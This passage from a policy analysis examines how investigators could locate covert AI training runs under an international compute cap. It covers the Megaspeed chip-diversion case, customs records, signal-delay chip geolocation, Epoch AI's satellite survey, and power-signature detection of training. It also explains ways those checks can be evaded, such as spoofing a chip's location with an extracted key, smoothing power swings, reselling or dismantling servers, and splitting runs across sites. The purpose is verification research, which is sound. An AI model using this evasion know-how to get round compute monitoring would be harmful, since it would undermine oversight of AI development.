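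The buyer's statement is the weakest record because the seller often has little other information. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes a case based on such statements. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, officers of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they bought. The controller of another company allegedly told Supermicro that his or her company would keep its servers and lease them to others. If the charges are true, an investigator who followed the invoices would have looked for the servers at the wrong companies.

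Nvidia seems to have recognized the problem by late 2024. It asked Dell and Supermicro to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had the servers, according to a report in The Information that Fortune cites.

### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Customs records have given outsiders a good view of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, according to Bloomberg (2026), and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Crypto News Navigator relays Malaysian and Indonesian customs data showing that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell line.

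The records also listed suppliers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for providing technology to China's military. The newspaper didn't need a subpoena because it got the records from ImportGenius, a commercial trade-data platform.

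Chips are much harder to trace after they clear customs. A Bloomberg investigation, summarized by Tom's Hardware, found gaps between the data-center capacity Megaspeed declared and the amount of hardware it imported. Smuggling to China would explain the gaps, but so would servers waiting in a warehouse for a power connection, or a Malaysian data hall that Megaspeed hadn't declared. Customs records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't track goods past the border.

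American agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check on June 24, 2025, which is meant to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. In a joint statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirm the check and an interview with Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, but give no result. The check was voluntary and Huang was present, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Nvidia said in 2025 that its own staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no sign of diversion.

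An inspection that finds most of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips does little to show that the missing ones weren't used to train an over-cap model. Two percent of the total is 2,720 chips, about the size of the cluster that trained Kimi K3. Inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chips to rule out a missing cluster of that size, and they would have to check every site at about the same time so that nobody could move servers between sites.

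### What is still in dispute

Nvidia and Bloomberg disagree about when the supply stopped. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its sales records. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed later imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). That would be about 23,000 chips at the average price in the customs records, about $34,000 each, or about 11,000 at the $70,000 that Unemployment Labs assumes for a chip in a new cluster. Both accounts could be true, since a server maker may have delivered an older order or a reseller may have supplied Megaspeed without telling Nvidia.

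The other dispute is over where the servers are now. Singapore's police and customs service have been investigating since February 2025. They established that the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. To find out whether somebody then sent them on, they needed records from the countries the servers came from and the countries where they ended up. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to American authorities since July 2025 produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role.

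After 21 months, the government had still not published an answer, even though it had legal powers and the company it was investigating was incorporated on its own territory. Most of the missing evidence was in other countries' files. An international agreement could require its members to hand over such files, which would probably help inspectors more than any new technology.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations, Nvidia and the server makers could check them. The census could then resolve much of the uncertainty about where the chips were, but only for late 2026.

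Malaysia has begun to investigate whether the Megaspeed subsidiary's imports later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The company now needs permission to obtain American exports, which Commerce will probably refuse, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

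Four days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Its reporters traced one rack of GB300s there to the server maker Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. They worked in the opposite direction, from a rack to its manufacturer. This is easier than finding where a manufacturer's racks went, since they may be in hundreds of buildings.

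GB300s are the right type of chip for K3, so K3 could have been trained at the Shanghai site. The site would be a serious candidate only if it held at least 1,000 of them by about May 2026, and a single traced rack normally holds 72. But even one rack could exceed the compute limit in the MIRI draft in about seven months.

### Why the records end in a list

Even if everything in the table above were complete and accurate, investigators would know only which buildings held enough chips of the right type on the right dates to train the model. They would not know in which of those buildings it was trained, because shipping records, like rental contracts, don't show what the chips compute.

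The list would be long in Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that the country imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, a total that includes older types and overlaps with Megaspeed's imports. If all of those chips stayed in the country, they would be enough for about 90 clusters of 3,000 chips each.

Knowing which company uses the chips considerably shortens the list of data centers to inspect. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into Malaysian data centers for use by ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Inspectors who suspected ByteDance of training an over-cap model would start with those sites. The sites would draw at least 70 MW in total, so inspectors could expect to find them. If they suspected another lab, they could put these sites near the bottom of the list, unless ByteDance or its landlord had lent out part of the capacity.

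The company named in import records is often not the one using the chips. Megaspeed, for example, leases Nvidia capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to Alibaba, according to Crypto News Navigator. An investigator who searched import records for Alibaba would miss those sites, and one who found Megaspeed would still need the leases to learn that Alibaba was the user.

A looser filter that kept every data center linked to China would still leave about a third of Southeast Asia's data-center capacity, and possibly much more. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the linked share between 32% and 63%. The range is presumably wide because "linked" can mean an owner, a lender or a tenant. The filter would also exclude the true site if a Chinese lab had rented from a landlord with no other Chinese connection.

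Resale breaks the paper trail without any smuggling. If a Malaysian company sells 50 servers to another company in Malaysia, the servers cross no border, so customs doesn't record the sale. An owner can also sell the whole company, which leaves even the name on the invoice unchanged. Re-export leaves a customs entry only if the exporter describes the goods truthfully. A dealer who dismantles the servers, as The Information's sources described in the DeepSeek case, can ship the parts in many small parcels with different descriptions.

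### How many chips have left the trail

Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from the list, so their number affects how much investigators should trust it. Published figures for that number differ by a factor of several hundred.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 individual exports of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 400 chips at Megaspeed's average price. C4ADS thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it had only a six-month window of government records and counted only chips mentioned explicitly in the documents, which would exclude a shipment labelled "computer parts".

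Experts told The New York Times that smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. The figure is uncertain because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice. At $34,000 per chip, each billion dollars would buy about 29,000 chips. The largest case is the $2.5 billion scheme with the dummy servers and the hair dryer. Fortune (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro and one defendant as a co-founder of the company. That defendant has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors don't claim that all the servers in the scheme reached China, and the total excludes undetected smuggling.

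The C4ADS figure is a lower bound. That many chips would not be enough for even one cluster like K3's, while 100,000 smuggled chips would be enough for more than 30. If the charges hold up, the prosecutions alone suggest that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled, so shipment records can't be relied on to give a complete list of candidate sites. An investigator could reasonably assign a large share of the probability to buildings that appear in no accurate record, perhaps a third or more for a Chinese model with a Blackwell fingerprint.

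### What a signal delay can prove

A verifier could locate a chip by timing its responses to servers around the world instead of following its paperwork. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlines a scheme for this in which the chip holds a secret key. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with the key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the response took. Because nobody could predict the number, the chip can't have computed the signature in advance.

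Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every router on the way takes some time. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer, since nothing outruns light in the cable by much. (Radio links are up to half again as fast, so a strict verifier would use a somewhat larger circle.)

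If the server is in Singapore, a circle with a 1,000 km radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometers, including all of peninsular Malaysia and the Indonesian capital, Jakarta. It includes no part of China, whose nearest coast, on Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply from a chip in Shanghai would take about 38 ms through fiber. A single well-placed server could therefore settle most of the argument about Megaspeed, which is over which country the chips are in, but an inspector would still have millions of square kilometers to search.

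Using more servers can shrink the area where a chip could be. Suppose a chip answers servers in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km apart, in 2 ms each. It must be within 200 km of both cities. Each circle covers about 126,000 square kilometers, but they overlap in a lens of roughly 18,000 square kilometers, about 265 km long and 100 km wide. A third server helps only if it is close to the chip or has a very direct cable to it. A 15 ms response to a server in Jakarta would only show that the chip is within 1,500 km of that city, which wouldn't narrow the area because the whole lens is already within that distance.

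Timing a chip's replies to a server is far too imprecise to identify the building it is in. The round-trip times from two data centers 2 km apart to any server differ by at most 0.02 ms, and ordinary variation in network traffic can easily exceed that. Timing can also leave the country uncertain. A reply to a Singapore server within 1 ms places the chip within 100 km of the server, but that area includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

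*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the secret key as the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in Shanghai could put it in a cheap computer in Johor, which would then respond in place of the chip, with a delay consistent with the chip being in Johor. A chip might also not respond at all. Many operators have good reasons to keep a training cluster off the public internet, so a missing response would be suspicious only if a rule required one.

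Like an inspection, a delay check shows only where a chip is now. The checks could help with a training run that ended months ago only if they were frequent and somebody kept the results. With a year of stored results, investigators could see, for example, that 3,000 chips had left Malaysia in January, and rule out every site those chips weren't near. They would still need other evidence that those chips had trained the model.

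### Location software and the shipment halt

Nvidia has built software that works partly on this principle. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, as an option that customers could install to monitor their own fleets. Customers who bought smuggled chips would presumably not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would remove that choice by requiring location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Sellers would also have to tell the US government if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill is aimed at diversion between countries, which can often be detected by locating a chip to within a circle of 1,000 km.

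In August 2025, sources said American officials had also tried a simpler method, hiding trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to a headline in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Unlike a delay check, a tracker can lead to a specific building, but it stops being useful once somebody finds it.

In late November 2026, after the American licensing rule took effect on November 19, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners not to ship servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) cites the Financial Times, whose sources did not know whether the halt would be temporary. Nvidia's instruction did not cover Brazil, the fifth country that needs the new licenses.

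A halt makes the investigators' work a little easier. While it lasts, developers in the four countries can use almost no servers beyond those already there, so an inventory taken now would stay accurate for longer than usual. A new Blackwell cluster that appeared in Johor in early 2027 would need an explanation. But a shortage also raises the price of chips already in the region, which gives their owners more reason to resell them, and customs records can't show resales within a country.

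Data centers may have to keep better records once shipments resume. A Thai industry source told The Nation Thailand that they would need to establish who owns each customer, who ends up using the chips and whether the customer passes access on to others. These requirements would come too late for K3 and DeepSeek V4, which were finished months earlier.

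## Epoch AI's satellite survey: finding data centers by cooling and power

Customs records may not accurately show smuggled chips, but the chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. Satellite pictures show some of the power and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it uses these pictures to survey AI data centers. The survey began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI now lists 96 sites.

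### From a news report to a number of chips

The researchers first need a rough location, which usually comes from news reports, company announcements, social media posts or other databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite pictures of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. When pictures aren't enough, they search for documents that give an address.

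Epoch AI's researchers then check that the building is a data center. Many warehouses have the same large, flat roof, but an AI data center normally also has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, their capacity, the owner and the address. But a permit only shows what a company is allowed to install, which may differ from what it has installed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the permits covered 15.

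The next step is to estimate the power. "We focus on cooling because it's a very useful clue," the Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns these measurements into the amount of heat that each unit can remove. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling capacity gives an estimate of the IT power, which is the power available to the servers and network equipment:

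IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Finally, the researchers divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment's power, to get the number of chips.

If a company hasn't disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the ones the site's owner was buying about three months before it opened. Epoch AI expresses the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed.

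### How accurate and complete the survey is

Specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit those same figures after finding larger errors. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which seems a safer margin for an investigator to use.

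Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Comparing several kinds of evidence helps catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

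As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an earlier data set, based on public reports, covered only 10–20%. But most of the survey's 96 sites are in the United States, including 14 in Texas. Elsewhere, permits may not be online and the equipment can look different. Chinese substations, for example, are often indoors. The survey is therefore weakest in the places where investigators would look for the training sites of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.

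Epoch AI says its survey may also be missing many data centers below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to campuses of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centers can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Even large data centers may be hard to find without a tip about where to look.

### Google Omaha: a known building with an uncertain user

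The survey can estimate a single site's power and computing capacity. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that three buildings at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, have 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 199,000 H100s.

| Building | Estimated opening | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
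| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |

One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, and the industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute for every 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures agree to within 1%, so the fan count worked very well here. But an investigator who mistook cooling capacity for IT power would overstate the building's 79 MW by a factor of about 2.7. Spare towers for breakdowns and hot days may explain part of the difference.

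The three buildings have the same IT power, yet the third has nearly three times the computing capacity of the first. The difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Google filled the newer building with newer versions of its own AI chips. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of computing capacity could be badly wrong even if the power estimate is right.

Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Rental arrangements for a particular site are often secret, and even confirming the user would not show what the chips were doing. At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, the whole campus could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about four hours. The survey can identify a building, an owner and an approximate capacity, but not whether a run of that size took place there.

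### Why training makes a building's load rise and fall

Electricity use could provide some of the missing information, because training makes it rise and fall in an unusual pattern. In each step, the chips work on separate pieces of the calculation and then exchange results. None can start the next step until the exchange is finished, so they all slow down together, typically about once a second. An H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly during these exchanges, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth the drop.

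Thousands of chips slow down together during training, so the changes in their power draw add up, whereas changes at random moments would mostly cancel out. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the substation and the grid connection therefore get the same sudden step in power as the racks. Inference may involve smaller groups of synchronized servers. It therefore causes smaller swings, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

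Researchers have tested three places to measure this, the closest being the chip itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read power, temperature, memory use and other built-in measurements once a second. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of Nvidia chip, and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so inspectors would need protected hardware to rely on them.

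Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an H200. They used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to the software. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would have to stand next to the server to attach the probe. Both methods could help inspectors only after they have found the right building.

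A meter on the whole facility's electricity supply would be more useful for comparing sites. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed software that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a bill based on 15-minute totals would not work.

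That test used only simulated data, so accuracy at a real data center could be lower. The software detects a regular rhythm, and a data center running a finished model over a large archive in batches could produce a similar one. Many different training runs could too. Operators who disguise training can reduce the accuracy of all three methods, though they usually lose considerable speed or computing power.

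A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at a 1% false-alarm rate an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, and a search covering 60 innocent sites would set off about 170. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this number by combining the results over a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. At that rate, investigators could watch 60 sites for a week and expect fewer than one false alarm.

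A power meter is less useful for checking whether a training run exceeded the compute limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power draw alone gives only a weak bound on how much computation took place.

### Measuring from outside the building

Grid companies already use sensors that record voltage and current many times a second, with precise time stamps. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of such records from Dominion, the utility that serves much of northern Virginia's data-center industry. The records contained a swing that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first took it for a fault in the grid, then traced it to the data centers' repeating workload. A workload's rhythm can therefore pass through a facility's power equipment and reach the grid.

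Another Dominion record shows how such a trace can mislead. An oscillation of nearly 15 cycles per second came from an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup-power equipment, not its AI work, was the source. Grid data had led the engineers to the facility, but an investigator who attributed the oscillation to training would have been wrong.

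*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes how, in simulations, a data center's power swings of about one cycle per second can spread over a wide area of the grid. Detecting a swing far away doesn't identify its source. The method in *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) needs sensors at the points where individual facilities connect to the grid, and an investigator would have to get those readings from the grid operator. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that even at the connection point, a change in the chips' work and a switch to backup power can look identical.

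None of these studies looked in grid records for a training run whose time and place were already known, so the distance at which an investigator could recognize one is still unknown.

The rhythm may also shrink because utilities want to limit rapid power swings, which are bad for the grid. *EasyRider*'s equipment turns an 80% drop at the rack into a gradual change over tens of seconds at the grid. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a facility's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to Cheerla. If a gigawatt run's power fell by 30% in each exchange, the swing would be about 300 MW, and the operator would have to smooth it. The same percentage drop in a 15 MW run would be about 4.5 MW, which the rule would probably allow. The rhythm may therefore disappear from the largest runs first, even if their operators aren't trying to hide it, although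 their total power use would still stand out.

Thermal imaging does not require grid data. SatVu, a London company, published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. The mine was probably the 700 MW Riot Platforms site, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Such an image can show that a site is running, but heat alone does not distinguish an AI cluster from a bitcoin mine, because both give it off. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research and reports no test of its accuracy.

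### A 15 MW run and a gigawatt run

The usefulness of power draw for finding the site depends mainly on the size of the run. Suppose one run draws 15 MW including cooling, while another needs 800 MW of IT power, or nearly a gigawatt with cooling. The compute figures below assume B200 chips at 35% utilization for 90 days.

| | Modest run | Very large run |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 15 MW | nearly 1 GW |
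| B200 chips | about 7,600 | about 440,000 |
| Training compute | 5×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^27 FLOP |
| Large enough sites in the survey | nearly all 96 | three or four |

Only three sites in Epoch AI's survey have an estimated IT power above 800 MW: New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037 MW), Colossus 2 in Memphis (946 MW) and Stargate Abilene (824 MW). Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, estimated at 636 MW, should be included too, because its actual power could easily be 1.4 times that, or about 890 MW. Investigators who knew the developer might need to visit only one of the four, since Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI each have a known connection to one of the top three. The survey could be missing a gigawatt campus outside the United States, though a campus that size would be much harder to overlook than a single hall. The short list also holds only if the developer didn't spread the run over several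 sites.

The survey rules out almost no locations for the 15 MW run. Its 96 sites have a combined capacity of 19.6 GW including cooling, enough for about 1,300 such runs at once. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates has a planned capacity of 100 MW in 20 halls, so the run would fill three of them. Many ordinary data centers outside the survey could also host it. On a gigawatt campus, the run's share of the load would be far below 20%, the smallest share that Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

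By Unemployment Labs' ranges, training each of the Chinese models with Blackwell fingerprints drew 16 MW at most, so power would have been little help in finding where any of them was trained.

This evidence is therefore less useful under a stricter cap, which prohibits more of the dangerous models but makes violations harder to locate. At the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, a 90-day violation needs only about 160 B200s and a third of a megawatt, which a small office building could supply. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, a 90-day violation would need about 160,000 B200s and 320 MW, so inspectors could ignore most of the world's data centers.

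### Looking back at past months

Investigators will often start after training has ended, so they need evidence from earlier months. Satellite pictures can provide it because companies and space agencies archive them. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Omaha to November 2021, four years before the survey opened.

Old pictures can also expose false dates. On April 21, 2025, the company behind the Ajman data center announced that its steel structures were complete. A picture from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Investigators could use the same method to check an operator's claim that a hall opened after a suspicious model was released.

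However, the archive has sharp pictures for only some days, and Epoch AI has five for Omaha. The European Sentinel-2 satellites take free pictures often, but each pixel covers 10 meters, which is too coarse for counting fans. A finished data center also looks much the same whether it is busy or idle. Old pictures can therefore rule out a site that wasn't ready in time, but they can't show which of the finished sites was training the model.

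High-resolution thermal images might show which sites were busy, but few such images exist. The camera on SatVu's first satellite failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, and the company didn't launch its second until March 30, 2026, after the winter in which DeepSeek probably trained most of V4.

Electrical evidence depends on records that somebody kept at the time. Old bills may show that a building used a lot of power in a given month, but the training rhythm is lost unless a fast enough meter recorded it. At two readings a second, a 90-day run produces about 15.6 million readings, which would fit easily on a phone. At least one utility, Dominion, has kept a year of this kind of grid data for its own purposes. Investigators should ask for such records before the utility deletes them.

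## Training runs spread over several sites

Investigators who search by power draw assume that all the training happened at one site. Developers have already split training runs between sites, and power shortages may make this more common. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on "a contiguous campus", but on current trends they expect the largest to need 9 GW by June 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses. If a run is divided among several campuses, a treaty that lets inspectors visit "the facility" would have to specify which campus that is.

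### One job on linked campuses

In most large runs, the chips are divided into groups, each with its own copy of the model, and the groups exchange results after each step. This is called data parallelism. *Agora* (2026) explains that the exchange keeps the weights of all the copies identical. The groups can be in different cities, but then they may have to wait for data to travel between them.

NVIDIA measured how much splitting a run between two sites slows training, using Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It trained the model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on 1,536 in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 ms for the round trip. Each site first combined its own results, which reduced traffic on the long link, and the chips kept calculating while the data traveled. The two sites together reached more than 96% of the single site's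 speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%. Investigators already have to allow for utilization between 30% and 50%, so a loss this small would not reveal that a run had been split.

Google has trained frontier models this way. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a family of models trained on several groups of 8,960 Google chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters". Epoch AI estimates that there were between 2 and 20 groups, or roughly 18,000 to 180,000 chips, and suspects that they were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all on one campus. If so, a single inspection could have covered the whole run. Google Cloud now advertises a network that can join more than a million chips at several sites into one training cluster.

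Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates what a much larger distributed run would require. The hypothetical 10 GW run would use about 3.7 million Blackwell chips in data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. In about 100 days, the chips would perform 5×10^28 operations, roughly 100 times as many as it took to train Grok 4.

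The run would need about 1.8 million updates, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows 5% of that time, about 250 ms, for the sites to exchange results:

24 ms for the signal to travel around the ring + 190 ms to send the data = 214 ms

Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Each link would have to carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. These figures are estimates for a network nobody has built. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because split runs are more complicated and have more points of failure.

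### Sites that exchange updates rarely

Sites can also each train a copy of the model for many steps and combine their changes only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It needs so little bandwidth that an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind that anyone could join, though participants were expected to have at least eight B200 chips. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, or about 160 chips if each had the minimum. They repeatedly trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Participants came and went, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run, so the sites and the distances between them were not fixed.

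The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 72×10^9 × 1.1×10^12 ≈ 4.8×10^23 FLOP,

nearly half the limit in the MIRI draft. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest runs of this type used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. They were growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. That is reassuring if the cap is close to the frontier. It is much less so if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, which a run only slightly more than twice the size of Covenant-72B would exceed.

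Loose coupling between sites can also make the model worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has had about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. An investigator who estimated compute from such a model's benchmark scores would therefore underestimate it, and might miss a violation close to the limit.

This penalty may be disappearing. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. He doesn't give the distances or the number of chips. In related experiments, models trained with the new method scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The largest models in the accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), had 9 billion parameters, so the result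 may not hold for much larger ones.

### Stages in different places

Developers may also pretrain a model at one site and move it to another for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the better attempts. For example, the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. More than 800 computers or small clusters, connected over the internet, generated the attempts, and a separate group of machines used them to update the weights. Epoch AI notes that generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the updates. INTELLECT-2's training sites therefore include Alibaba's data centers, the location of the machines that updated the weights and, if generating attempts counts as training, the locations of the more than 800 computers or clusters that did so.

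Sending a model to another site between training stages barely reduces efficiency. A 32-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up 64 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in about an hour and a half. Spreading the reinforcement learning itself over several sites reduces efficiency somewhat more, because the remote machines often work with a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

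Under a cap on total compute, the site that did most of the work may not be the one where the model went over the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, pretraining at one site takes 9×10^23 FLOP, and reinforcement learning at another takes 2×10^23. The first site did 82% of the work, but the model passed the limit at the second. If one developer ran both stages, inspectors need the records from both sites. If a second developer downloaded the first one's open model and ran the reinforcement learning, only the second developer broke the rule.

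The model may have been initialized at yet another site. Even if it wasn't, a site whose chips don't match the hardware fingerprint could have done part of the training, because one run can mix chips of different generations, as Douillard reports. The two chip types used for DeepSeek V4, however, belong to two separate models, so they don't show that DeepSeek split either run.

### Searching for a group of sites

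The hypothetical run of 5×10^25 FLOP needs about 8,200 B200s and 16 MW for 90 days. If it were split equally among four sites, each would need about 2,050 chips and 4 MW. An investigator who ruled out every site below 16 MW could therefore miss all four. A minimum size makes sense only for the combined capacity of sites that could have worked together.

But a split run also gives investigators more chances to find a site. If they had a 30% chance of finding one large site, and an independent 20% chance of finding each of four small ones, they would be more likely to find at least one of the small sites (59%) than the large one. Finding one small site helps only if it leads them to the others.

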